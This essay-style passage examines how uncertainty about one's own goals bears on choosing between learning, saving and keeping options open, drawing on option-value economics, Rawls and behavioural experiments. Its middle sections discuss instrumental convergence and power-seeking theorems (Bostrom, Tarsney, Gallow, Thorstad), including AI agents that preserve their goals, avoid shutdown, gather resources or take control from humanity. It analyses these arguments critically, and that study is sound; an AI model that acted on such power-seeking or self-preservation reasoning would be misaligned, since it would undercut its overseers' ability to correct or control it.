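Fisher restates the 1974 model with two periods. A planner can build in a valley now, or leave it alone and decide later. Suppose building now brings a benefit of 1 in the first period and 5 in the second. Leaving the valley alone brings nothing in the first period, but in the second the planner can still build and get 5, or keep the valley wild. A wild valley will be worth either 8 or 0, with equal probability, depending on how much people turn out to care about it.

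| Choice now | If the planner will not learn | If the planner will learn |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Leave alone | max(5, 4) = 5 | (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5 |

A planner who will not learn how much people care should build at once, because the wild valley is worth only 4 on average. A planner who will learn should wait. Leaving the valley alone is worth 1.5 more with learning than without it, and environmental economists call this difference quasi-option value. In general it is

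E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

where E stands for the expected value and the benefits are those of the second period. This has the same form as the value of information, and it can never be negative.

Fisher also states that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker will learn by waiting, and that the information has value only because she is still free to choose. Likewise, in the example of the tool and the money, learning her goal is worth 0.45 to the decision maker if she still has the money, and nothing if she has already bought a tool that she can't exchange.

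Economists also use a second measure of option value, and confusing the two can overstate the case for waiting. The second comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on business investment, in which a firm can build a factory now or wait until it knows the price of its product. Fisher argues that the two measures are formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014) separates them more carefully. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if one preserves, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of preserving if one will learn. In the valley, the two values are 1.5 and 0.5, respectively, because a planner who waits gives up a project worth 6, not 5. Someone deciding whether to keep her options open needs the smaller figure, Dixit and Pindyck's. For the agent with the money, that measure is 0.4, the difference between 0.9 and the 0.5 she could have had from the tool.

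An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Its example of irreversible investment is a fishing fleet, which is hard to convert to any other use. Villagers who don't know whether they want to live from fishing or tourism have a reason to delay buying boats if a few more seasons will help them decide. If they will be just as unsure in ten years, they lose ten years of fishing or tourism by waiting and still have to guess.

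### When the prospect of learning reduces saving

If flexibility is useful only to people who will learn, those who expect to learn more should presumably want more of it. This is the main idea of Jones and Ostroy's *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (1984). They call one position more flexible than another if it leaves a larger set of later positions within reach at any given cost, and they argue that demand for flexible positions rises with how much information people expect. They also use the idea in a simple model of why people hold money, which costs little to exchange for other things. In the tool example, each extra percentage point in the chance of learning adds 0.0045 to the value of the money and nothing to that of the tool.

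In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) shows that the rule is reliable for some decisions but not for others. It always holds for an irreversible, all-or-nothing choice, because better information later can improve the result of waiting but not the result of a choice that is already final. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the rule also holds for decisions made by degrees. A planner who expects to learn more about the future value of farmland will pave less of it now. A producer who can order machines cheaply today or at a higher price later will order fewer today.

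But the rule can fail for saving, the most obvious way to build up general resources. Epstein considers a person who spreads her wealth over three periods and will learn something about the return on her savings before the second decision. Better information gives her a reason to save more, because she can make better use of the money she carries forward. It also gives her a reason to save less, because she will be better off later and can afford to spend more now. Which reason is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. She saves more if it is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

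Epstein's saver is unsure about returns, but the same thing can happen when people are unsure about their goals. Suppose someone divides her wealth between spending now and funding a goal in old age. Her goal is equally likely to be either of two, and money spent on the wrong one does no good. If she learns which is hers, she puts all her savings into it, but if she never learns, her best plan is to split them equally, which wastes half the money. If she gives equal weight to now and later and earns no interest, she should save the following shares of her wealth.

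| Relative risk aversion | Share saved if she will learn her goal | Share saved if she will never learn it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 59% |

The person in the last row saves more if she will never learn, to make up for the half she expects to waste. So goal uncertainty that will never be resolved can be a reason to save more, but it is not a reason to keep the savings general. She already knows she will put half into each goal, so if specialised goods for both are available now and would serve those goals better than the money would, she should buy them.

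*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning favours flexible choices in more cases than economists had generally recognised. This effect can fail when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which in this table goes with high risk aversion. It holds if information is worth more to people who have more flexibility. The saver in the last row doesn't meet that condition. The more she has saved, the less it matters to her which goal is right, because she can afford to waste some of the money.

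### What menu choices reveal

Economists also treat a preference for flexibility as evidence that someone expects to learn. If someone pays extra for a longer menu, she probably expects to learn something later, and economists may be able to infer what it is from her choices between menus.

An observer using Kreps's model could not tell which future tastes a person considers possible, because different sets of tastes could explain the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this problem by letting people choose between menus of lotteries, so that essentially only one set of tastes fits their choices.

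Finding the probability of each taste is harder. A 50% chance of a taste that makes an item worth 10 adds as much to the value of a menu as a 25% chance of a taste that makes it worth 20. This resembles the problem of comparing value across moral views. *Contingent preference for flexibility* separates probability from value by examining how a person's demand for flexibility changes with circumstances that affect the odds of each taste but not the tastes themselves. Ahn and Sarver (2013) add data on what people later pick from their menus. If Bob correctly foresees that he will order x on half of all evenings and y on the other half, an observer can work out both the probabilities and how much each taste matters to him.

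The comparison can also expose mistakes. Ahn and Sarver describe people who undervalue flexibility because they overlook a taste that later determines what they choose. Among people who follow the power maxim, the opposite mistake of overvaluing flexibility is probably more common. Someone who has spent twenty years keeping six careers open, and still knows no more about which she wants, has overestimated her chance of learning.

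Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, distinguishes gradual learning about a fixed taste from a taste that changes over time. An observer who sees only one round of choices can't tell them apart, but several rounds may be enough. One of Duraj's examples is a student who may end up in finance, technology, government, graduate school or a start-up. In her first years she learns both what she likes and what jobs she is likely to get. At some point she knows what she likes, though her job prospects remain uncertain. Duraj shows how an observer could tell from her choices when that happens, and which of two students gets there sooner. She may then still want to keep her options open because of the job market, but no longer because she is unsure of her goals.

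A person who expects to learn may still prefer to have fewer options. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, study people who fear being asked afterwards why they didn't choose the option that turned out best. In their example, a doctor will see an informative but imperfect test report before treating a patient. With two ordinary treatments available, the expected benefit is 6. Adding an experimental third treatment raises it to 6.5, but also raises the average gap in benefit between the treatment she picks and the one that was best in hindsight from 2 to 3.5. If the blame for each point of that gap is worse for her than losing a third of a point of benefit, she is better off without the experimental treatment.

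Menu choices alone therefore can't show how much such a person expects to learn. Cheung and Wang prove that these choices reveal only the minimum levels of her information and her fear of blame, and that an observer needs data on her later choices to determine the actual levels. Their doctor learns about patients, not about her own goals, but the model also covers people who blame themselves. A student who kept both medicine and music open may regret whichever she gave up, so she could reasonably prefer to have had only one of them, even if she was sure to find out which she wanted.

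## How general are general resources?

The earlier example assumed that money would serve both of the agent's possible goals equally well, so taking money instead of a tool got her 0.9 whichever goal turned out to be hers. Suppose instead that money yields 0.9 if she has the first goal but only 0.3 if she has the second. Money is then the better choice only if she has at least a one-in-three chance of learning her goal in time, up from one in nine. If money does nothing for the second goal, the tool is better even if she is certain to learn. The case for general resources therefore depends on how many goals they serve.

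### Goods that everyone is supposed to want

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls based an argument on means that serve any goal. He asks which principles of justice people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their class, wealth or talents. Their uncertainty about their goals is also extreme, because they don't know their conception of the good, meaning their idea of what makes a life worth living.

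People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance can still choose, because they know they will need what he calls primary goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists these as basic rights and freedoms, opportunities, powers, money and other wealth, and the "social bases of self-respect", which are features of institutions that help people feel their plans are worth pursuing. The "powers" are those that come with an office or profession, such as a judge's, not a general ability to bring about outcomes. Rawls calls income and wealth "all-purpose means", and the people behind the veil assume that they would normally want more primary goods rather than less.

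The people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance learn what they value once they have agreed on principles, and they then live under those principles. General resources have flexibility value only if people later learn what they value, so Rawls's argument does not show that these resources would help people who never do.

In *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Piper summarises two objections from 1973. Adina Schwartz argued that if people behind the veil prefer more primary goods, they will help to create a society that prefers more wealth to less, which would be unacceptable to someone who then discovers she is a socialist. Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods favours individualistic conceptions of the good over those that depend on how people live together. For example, a woman may find that she wants to live in a village that owns its land in common, but her share of income won't buy her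 that life if everyone around her prefers to own land privately.

Rawls replies in the book that nobody has to accept a larger share than she wants. This helps a would-be monk, who can give his money away, but not the woman who wants the village, because she also needs other people to want less.

In his later work, Rawls instead bases primary goods on three interests: carrying out one's own plan of life, being able to form and revise such a plan, and having a sense of justice. Primary goods are now what free and equal citizens need, and Rawls accepts that principles of justice will rule out some ways of life. He answers Schwartz and Nagel mostly by giving up the claim that primary goods serve every conception of the good equally. The new basis also gives people a reason to want some primary goods before they know their goals. A person who is free to change her religion, for instance, can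 more easily find out which religion she believes.

### Instrumental convergence

Writers on artificial intelligence make a similar claim about machines, called instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that many intelligent agents would probably pursue some of the same means because those means are useful for a wide range of goals. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence* compares this to drivers who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel at some point.

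The means usually said to serve a wide range of goals include staying alive, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring technology and resources. Reasons for each are easy to find, but it is harder to define "a wide range of goals" precisely enough to prove the claim. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that the argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal.

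### Power as a choice of lotteries

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* offers one way to make the claim precise. An agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Each strategy it could follow gives it a lottery, which is a probability for every outcome. If L(t) is the set of lotteries available from a position *t*, and u(o) is how much the agent values outcome *o*, then the position is worth

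u(t) = max₍ₗ in L(t)₎ Σₒ l(o) × u(o)

to an agent who maximises expected value. Here l(o) is the probability that lottery *l* gives to outcome *o*. The wider the range of lotteries, the more power the agent has.

To represent an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal, Tarsney draws the goal at random from a probability distribution. The distribution must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any pattern of values, and it must give zero probability to an agent who values every outcome equally, because such an agent has no real goal. The results have to hold for every distribution that meets these conditions.

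Under the simplest definition, inclusion, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. A student who is sure of a place in either medicine or music has more power in this sense than one who is sure only of a place in medicine. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller one. The agent can't do worse with the larger set, because it still contains its favourite lottery from the smaller one, and each extra lottery is better than anything in the smaller set under some goals. Under other goals the agent may be indifferent and toss a coin, so it isn't certain to choose the larger set.

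A stronger definition, interiority, requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose there are three possible careers. In one position, an agent can choose any lottery that gives each career at least a 20% chance, so it can raise its favourite to 60%. In another, the minimum is 10%, so it can raise its favourite to 80%. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three careers will prefer the second position, because it can take the lottery it would have chosen in the first and move some probability from a worse career to a better one. Every such agent would also accept some risk of getting nothing in order to reach the second position. An agent that cares only about its favourite career would accept a risk of up to 25%, because 0.75 × 80% is 60%.

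Both definitions compare positions that lead to the same outcomes. But a person who can choose between Paris and Rome seems to have more power than one who can only go to Oslo, even though neither set of options contains the other. A third definition relabels the outcomes in one set before checking whether the other set contains it. If "Oslo" and "Paris" swap names in the second person's set, the first person's set contains it.

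| How the more powerful position's set of lotteries relates to the other | Chance that an agent with a random goal chooses more power |
|---|---|
| Includes it | More than half |
| Extends beyond it in every direction | 1 |
| Includes it after relabelling | At least half |
| Extends beyond it in every direction after relabelling | More than half, but not always 1 |

Relabelling weakens the results because a smaller set of options may contain the one thing the agent wants. For example, someone who loves Oslo and dislikes both Paris and Rome will choose an option that leads only to Oslo over one that lets them pick between Paris and Rome, even though the first gives them less power.

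### Positions that no measure of power can rank

These definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that ranking them all requires assuming more about the agent's goals. The proof compares two positions, each with ten possible outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

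| Agent's goal | Chance of success if it can rule out one outcome | Chance of success if it can triple the odds of one |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Reach one good outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. An agent with a random goal will probably choose whichever position the more common kind of agent prefers. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we also don't know which kind is more common, and no ranking of the two positions can be right in both cases. One could still rank all positions by averaging the agent's power to bring about each possible set of outcomes, but this ranking wouldn't reliably predict what agents choose.

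A person unsure of her own goals can do a little better by estimating the probability that she is hard to please. Suppose she will know her goal before she has to use her power, and success is worth the same to her whether or not she is hard to please. On these numbers, she should prefer to triple the odds of one outcome if there is more than a 37.5% chance that only one outcome would satisfy her. Savings often work like the first kind of power, because they protect people against disasters. A famous mentor is more like the second. People who plan to "choose power" therefore need some idea of their goals to know which kind to choose.

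The gaps matter less for agents who might gain almost complete control. If an agent can bring about any outcome with certainty, no other position can be better for it, and almost complete control is nearly as good. Tarsney thinks the results would predict more about a very capable AI system with a good chance of such control than about an agent in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people control only a little and pursuing power can mean giving up a quiet private life. Most people choosing a career or saving for a house are in the second situation.

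### Information as power, and money as power

Tarsney counts both information and resources as power. An agent can always ignore free information, as in the proof of Good's theorem, so it keeps every lottery it had and may gain others. It therefore has at least as much power as before, in the sense that its new set of lotteries includes the old one, although treating information as free is a slight idealisation.

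Resources such as money, energy and computing power could give an agent more power in the stronger sense, by improving its chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Tarsney describes this connection as more tenuous, because assuming that resources help with every goal takes quite a bit of idealisation. Money, for example, doesn't help a person whose only aim is to forgive her father, and one such goal is enough to make the assumption false.

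Gaining resources can also make it hard to return to the options one had before. A woman who inherits a fortune can still take the bus, but she can no longer find out which of her new friends would have liked her if she were poor. If she could give the money away and be exactly where she was, the inheritance would at least satisfy inclusion. Information is easier to set aside, though people can't always ignore what they have learned.

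On Tarsney's definitions, the claim that information serves any goal needs less idealisation than the same claim about money. This counts against the idea that power is the general response to goal uncertainty and information a special one. But the definitions don't measure how much an agent gains from either, so they don't show that information is worth more. A free fact may be almost useless, while a large sum of money may help a great deal with nine goals out of ten.

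### Valuable to have but not worth pursuing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue it. A billion dollars would be useful to most people, but few try to make it, because they would have to give up time they value more and would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to build up resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

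Gallow then considers an agent whose desires are random. The observer has no reason to think the agent will like any possible world better than another, and learning how much it likes one doesn't help predict how much it would like the others. For any two acts, or any two complete plans, the agent is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. Gallow still finds that the agent tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve its desires, and to keep more choices for later. None of these three biases is a general bias towards acquiring resources.

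The last bias comes closest to the power maxim. Suppose an agent sees one of ten prizes each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. The first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being its favourite, so an agent who knows what it wants will wait on the first day nine times out of ten. But this bias can favour danger over safety. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so agents who settle on a plan in advance and stick to it will usually play.

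The bias against chance may also be a bias against inquiry. Gallow notes that an agent who plans to become more intelligent can't yet tell what it will choose afterwards, which makes the result less predictable. The same seems true of a student who spends a summer finding out what she values, since she could end up working in a hospital or playing in an orchestra. That doesn't make her summer a bad idea, so a bias found in agents with random desires is little evidence of what is good for someone unsure of her goals.

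A reader of Gallow's draft objected that in a long series of decisions, most agents with random desires would start by acquiring technology and resources to gain more control later. Gallow replied that more plans start this way, but they also leave more to chance, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. The reader answered that comparing two complete plans misses the point, because even if any two are equally likely to be preferred, nearly all the best plans might begin with improving one's technology. The reader added that this could happen even in a fully predictable world where better technology makes each action more effective without adding new ones, so that neither of Gallow's effects applies. The reader's point about counting plans seems right, and Gallow's own argument about keeping choices for later relies on similar counting. Whether it supports acquiring resources depends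 on how often resources make later actions more effective.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than they seem to. Tarsney's agents can reach the same outcome from different positions and don't care how they got there. Gallow lets agents care about the route, so reaching Paris after years of saving counts as a different outcome from reaching it at once. No position then offers every lottery that another does, so the first two definitions of power no longer apply. Tarsney accepts that an agent may dislike seeking power as such, but argues that an observer with no information should think the agent equally likely to enjoy it. The route often matters a great deal to people who are unsure of their goals. If a person would have to spend fifteen years in a job she dislikes, she shouldn't treat that large part of her life as a neutral way of reaching an outcome.

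Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related point about agents with several goals. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that AI systems would take control from humanity must show that they would want power enough to sacrifice everything else they value, and Thorstad argues that the best-known theorems don't show this. Some show only that agents would keep their options open or avoid being shut down. The theorems also assume very little about how people will design AI systems, so unsurprisingly they prove little about what those systems will want.

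### The agent's own ignorance

In all of these results, the agent knows its goal and only the observer doesn't. Tarsney also assumes that the agent is sure its goal won't change. The observer wants to know how likely the agent is to choose more power, while someone unsure of her own goals wants to know how much that power is worth to her, and the two answers can differ.

This difference also appears in a case that Tarsney uses to show the limits of relabelling. Suppose a student thinks she is equally likely to value medicine, music or teaching, and has to choose between two training schemes. The first gives her a 1/2 chance of medicine, 1/3 of music and 1/6 of teaching. The second lets her choose later between two lotteries over the same careers, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. She wants only to end up in the right career.

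| Scheme | If she values medicine | If she values music | If she values teaching | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 33% | 17% | 33% |
| Second, if she will learn her goal before choosing | 33% | 67% | 17% | 39% |
| Second, if she will never learn it | 33% or 17% | 50% or 67% | 17% | 33% |

The second scheme offers more power after relabelling. An observer who thinks the student already knows her goal can't predict which scheme she will take, because she is as likely to prefer medicine to music as the reverse. These even odds don't account for how much is at stake in each case. If she doesn't know her goal yet but will learn it in time, she should take the second scheme, because it gives her a better chance on average.

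If she will never learn, both schemes give her a one-in-three chance. Any other options would also be equally good for her if she is as ignorant of her goal as the observer is. When every outcome is equally likely to be the good one, all outcomes have the same expected value, so no lottery is better than any other. The power to bring about any outcome for certain would be worth nothing to her, because she wouldn't know which to choose. She would act like the agents that Tarsney leaves out because they have no real goal. The results on instrumental convergence therefore can't show that agents should seek power because they don't know what they want.

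Real people rarely know that little about their goals. Someone who is at least sure she doesn't want to die early can spend money on medical care, even if she never learns anything more about what she wants. But then she is using what she already knows about her goals.

### Others want the same things

A resource that serves nearly everyone's goals is often expensive because nearly everyone wants it. For example, someone who saves for an unknown goal by buying land in a growing city has to outbid people who already know what they want to build there. Saving can still be worthwhile despite the expense.

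Power isn't always competitive. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza each have complete power over it because they are all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, one person can have that power only if the others don't. The same is true of a seat in parliament. If all the interest groups that are unsure what they want double their spending on influence, each may end up with about as much influence as before and less money. Learning about one's own values doesn't usually leave less for others to learn, so societies have more reason than individuals do to favour inquiry over the pursuit of influence.

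Another response is to leave shared resources usable. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in an essay on LessWrong, describe someone in a restaurant who tries not to get in other people's way. She can do this without knowing their final goals, because people with different goals need many of the same things. This approach also suits someone unsure of her own goals, who may later need a kitchen that other people have kept clean. It only works if enough people cooperate.

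More options can be a burden even when nobody else wants them. Gallow notes that people take longer to choose from a long menu, and that someone with more options than her friends may face resentment and competition. Neither burden appears in the economists' models of flexibility, where an extra option never does harm.

### Changed by what one holds

Accumulating resources can also change what a person wants. Someone who goes into banking to save money before deciding what it is for spends her days with people who care about money, gets used to a large flat, and may eventually want mainly to keep it. She would then be sure of her goal without having learned what she originally wanted to know.

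How much this matters depends on whether she judges by the goals she had at the start or the ones she ends up with. By the later goals, nothing has gone wrong. Suppose she judges by the earlier ones. In the original example, money was worth 0.9 if she learned which of her two goals was hers, and the tool was worth 0.5. If there is a chance *d* that earning the money will replace both goals with a taste for wealth, and she counts that outcome as 0, the money is worth 0.9(1 − *d*). The tool is then better if *d* is more than 4/9, or about 44%, even if she would otherwise be certain to learn which goal is hers.

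Philosophers disagree about whether an agent needs to guard against such changes. Gallow's model suggests that agents with random desires will often protect those desires, because with different ones they would probably make choices they now dislike. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. Someone who doesn't yet know her goals also can't easily tell whether a change has damaged them or helped her discover them. But if she would have expected the same change in anyone who took the job, whatever they valued beforehand, it is probably weak evidence about what she valued all along.

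### How much is enough

Knowing one's goal usually gives one a reason to stop accumulating. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* uses this point against Rawls. It compares a life plan to wanting to climb a particular mountain and primary goods to climbing boots. A climber who has good boots gains nothing from a second pair, so it is unclear why people who want to carry out a plan should always prefer more primary goods. Behind the veil of ignorance they have a reason, because they don't know how expensive their plan will be, but the same uncertainty can lead a person to keep saving for far too long.

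Suppose a woman with forty working years left is unsure of her true goal. There is a 60% chance that she wants to write novels, which would take five years of savings; a 30% chance that she wants to start a school, which would take ten; and a 10% chance that she wants to endow a hospital, which would take thirty. She gets one point for each year she spends on her true goal and nothing if she can't afford it. She is too busy to find out which goal is hers until she stops earning, and she can't go back to earning afterwards.

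| Years of saving | Goals she can afford | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Novels | 0.6 × 35 = 21 |
| 10 | Novels, school | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |
| 30 | All three | 1 × 10 = 10 |

She should stop saving after ten years. If she saves until she is ready for anything, she loses nearly two thirds of what she could have had, because she spends thirty years preparing for a goal she probably doesn't have. If she learns her goal within the first five years without losing any earnings, she can expect 0.6 × 35 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 31 points. Once she knows her goal, she knows how much she needs, so in most cases she can stop earlier.

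### Chocolates and closing doors

People may find it hard to stop accumulating resources even when they know what the resources are for. In *Overearning*, Hsee and colleagues (2013) gave people five minutes in which they could listen to pleasant music or interrupt it with unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They then had five minutes to eat the chocolates and couldn't take any home. Those who could earn at a fast rate expected to eat 3.75 chocolates on average, but they earned 10.74 and ate 4.26, so they put up with a lot of noise for chocolates they had to leave behind. Hsee and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation" and argue that people tend to work until they are tired rather than until they have enough.

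The experiment shows that people can accumulate too much when a reasonable stopping point is easy to see, but not that people who are unsure of their goals save too much. The participants knew exactly what the chocolates were for, and at most were unsure how many they would want. Leftover chocolate was also worthless to them, unlike leftover money, which can go to children or charity. Still, people who go on earning past an obvious limit are unlikely to get better at stopping when the limit is uncertain.

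*Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) tested whether people give up too much to keep their options open. Players of a computer game had 100 clicks to use in three rooms. Each click inside a room paid a small, varying sum, while changing rooms used up a click and paid nothing. The rooms paid about the same on average, so players had little reason to keep moving between them. For some players, the doors of rooms they weren't using shrank and eventually disappeared unless they went back. These players changed rooms more often to keep the doors open, and they earned about 15% less than players whose doors remained available. Many kept doing this even when changing rooms also cost them money.

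In another version, players could bring back a lost door for free whenever they liked, yet they still tried to stop doors from disappearing. This suggests that they disliked seeing an option disappear more than they valued being able to use it later. People may likewise choose a longer menu only because they hate to lose anything on it, so their choice doesn't necessarily show that they expect to learn something.

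But these players knew their goal was to earn money. They were unsure only which room paid best, and they could learn most of what they needed to know from a few clicks in each. Someone who keeps up both her medical studies and her violin may be making the same mistake, but the experiment can't show that she is. The two careers could differ far more in value to her than the rooms did to the players, and she may be about to find out which she wants.

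## Dividing effort between learning and saving

Almost anyone can both find out what she wants and build up the means to get it, but she has to decide how to divide her limited time and money between the two. A small illustrative model shows what the best division depends on.

Suppose an agent has *r* units of resources and spends them all on the goal she thinks is most likely to be hers. She is right with probability *q*. Each unit earns one point if spent on her true goal and nothing otherwise, so her expected score is *r* × *q*. Because this is a product, she should spend her next month of effort on whichever brings the larger percentage increase, saving to raise *r* or learning to raise *q*.

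| Where she starts | Result now | After a month of study | After saving one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 10, q = 0.6 | 6 | 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 | 11 × 0.6 = 6.6 |
| r = 10, q = 0.9 | 9 | 10 × 0.93 = 9.3 | 11 × 0.9 = 9.9 |

If she is 60% sure of her goal, studying raises *q* by a quarter and saving raises *r* by a tenth, so she should study. If she is already 90% sure, studying raises *q* by only a thirtieth, so she should save.

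Learning can improve an agent's result only up to a limit, while savings can keep growing. An agent who is 60% sure of her goal can multiply her result by at most 1.67 by learning more, and money invested at 5% a year would grow by that factor in ten and a half years. An agent with ten equally likely goals can gain tenfold from learning, and would have to invest for 47 years at the same rate to match that.

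In this model, learning and saving are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Raising *q* by 0.1 is worth one point to someone with 10 units and ten points to someone with 100. An extra unit is worth 0.6 points to someone who is 60% sure and 0.9 to someone who is 90% sure. It is therefore usually best to do some of both. Suppose she starts out 50% sure, can spend each month either saving one unit or studying, and gains less from each additional month of study.

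| Months of study | q | Result if she has ten months | Result if she has twenty months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 5.9 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 5.0 | 13.3 |

She should study for two months out of ten, or three out of twenty. With more time she should study longer, but for a smaller share of the total.

### When the rich need to know less

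The model assumes that more money always helps achieve the true goal, but many goals can be fully achieved with a limited amount. Suppose an agent's goal is A with 60% probability and B with 40%, and 10 units of money would fully satisfy either. If she doesn't know which goal is hers, she will fund A first and put whatever is left into B.

| Units she holds | Result without information | Result with perfect information | Value of the information |
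|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 15 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Up to 10 units, more money makes information more valuable, as before. Beyond 10 units, money and information are substitutes, and at 20 units she no longer needs to know which goal is hers because she can pay for both. Similarly, a father who can't tell whether his daughter would prefer piano or swimming lessons has a problem only if he can't afford both. Information also makes money less useful beyond 10 units. With 15 units, she would gain 0.4 points from another unit if she had no idea which goal was hers, but nothing if she knew.

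Most goals have no exact point at which they are satisfied, and each extra unit of spending does a little less good than the one before. If the probabilities are still 60% and 40%, the effect of wealth then depends on how quickly the value of spending levels off.

| How value rises with spending on the true goal | What doubling her wealth does to the value of perfect information |
|---|---|
| In proportion | Doubles it |
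| With the square root | Raises it by 41% |
| With the logarithm | Leaves it the same |
| More slowly still (relative risk aversion of 2) | Halves it |

Logarithmic utility, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 1, separates the cases where information and resources are complements from those where they are substitutes. It also separated savers who saved more when they expected to learn from those who saved less. The table measures information by how much good it does the agent. In every row, she would pay between 40% and 50% of her wealth for certainty, so a rich agent may pay more than a poor one for information that does her less good.

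A good compromise can also substitute for knowledge. Suppose again that each goal can absorb any amount. Without information, a unit spent on A is worth 0.6 on average, and certainty would raise that to 1, a gain of 0.4. If another option is worth 0.8 per unit under either goal, she will choose it unless she learns more, so certainty adds only 0.2 per unit. Someone torn between medicine and music might find music therapy nearly as satisfying as the one she really wants, and would then have less reason to agonise over the choice. Unlike general savings, this compromise delivers its full value even if she never learns which goal is hers.

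Information is also worth less to an agent who is only partly free to act on it. *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility* (Merkhofer, 1977) compares the value of information under different assumptions about this freedom. Information can't be worth more to a constrained agent than perfect information would be to someone fully free to act. For example, the agent with 10 units in the table above would gain 4 points from certainty. If she has already committed her money to A and can move only half of it, she gains 5 points when B turns out to be her goal, which happens 40% of the time, so the same certainty is worth 2 points. In the compromise case, the extra option improved what she would do without information, while here only her freedom to respond changes, so the two results are consistent.

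*Decision Flexibility in a Learning Environment*, a report prepared with the research institute SRI, concludes that the usual methods of analysis tend to produce plans that are too rigid. It finds that the right amount of flexibility depends on how uncertain the planner is, what she will learn, what she gives up by staying flexible, and how bad a mistake would be.

### Which to do first

The product r × q is the same whether she saves or studies first. In practice the order can matter more than the split.

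At a 5% annual return, money saved at 25 grows sevenfold by 65, so a month spent studying one's goals at 25 costs seven times as much in retirement savings as a month spent at 65. Someone who plans to give everything away at 65 should therefore save first and study her goals shortly before giving. But if she pursues her goals throughout her life, for instance through her work, the sooner she finds an answer, the more of those forty years it improves. An early answer also helps if it tells her which specialised resources to build up.

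Learning about one's goals often takes resources. A student who can't pay her rent can't spend an unpaid summer on a hospital ward, however much she would learn there. She has to save first, though only as much as the summer costs.

People sometimes become surer of their goals without studying them. If an agent will go from 60% to 75% sure of hers over the next five years just by getting older, a course of study that made her 75% sure today wouldn't improve how she spends money she was going to keep until then anyway. She should save and wait. The couple choosing a house are in this position.

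Deadlines are a reason to learn early. If a medical school stops taking applicants at 30, a woman who finds out at 35 that she wanted to be a doctor has learned it too late. Some learning also has to start early because money can't speed it up. A rich foundation can hire fifty philosophers to read everything on a question in one year, but it can't find out in one year how people feel about a policy after living with it for twenty.

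### Invest, study or give

A foundation that is unsure of its goals can fund the goal it finds most plausible, pay for research, or invest its money and decide later. The economist Philip Trammell has argued for patient philanthropy, which means investing the money, possibly for centuries, before giving it away. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) interviewed him about the idea in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...*.

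Trammell's main argument depends on other people's impatience. Suppose that the cost of doing someone a given amount of good rises by 4% a year as people get richer, and that people care 2% less about their own wellbeing for each year it lies in the future. They will then want about 6% interest before they lend. A donor who cares equally about wellbeing at any date can earn that 6% while the cost of doing good rises by only 4%, so she can do roughly 2% more good for each year she waits, and nearly seven times as much after a century. This raises *r* just as much for a donor who is certain of her goal.

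Trammell also expects later donors to know more. Some of that knowledge is about means, since a donor two hundred years ago couldn't have known that bed nets would prevent malaria. Philanthropists began to care about farmed animals only fairly recently, which looks more like a discovery about goals. If later donors have both more money and a better idea of which goals to spend it on, the two advantages multiply.

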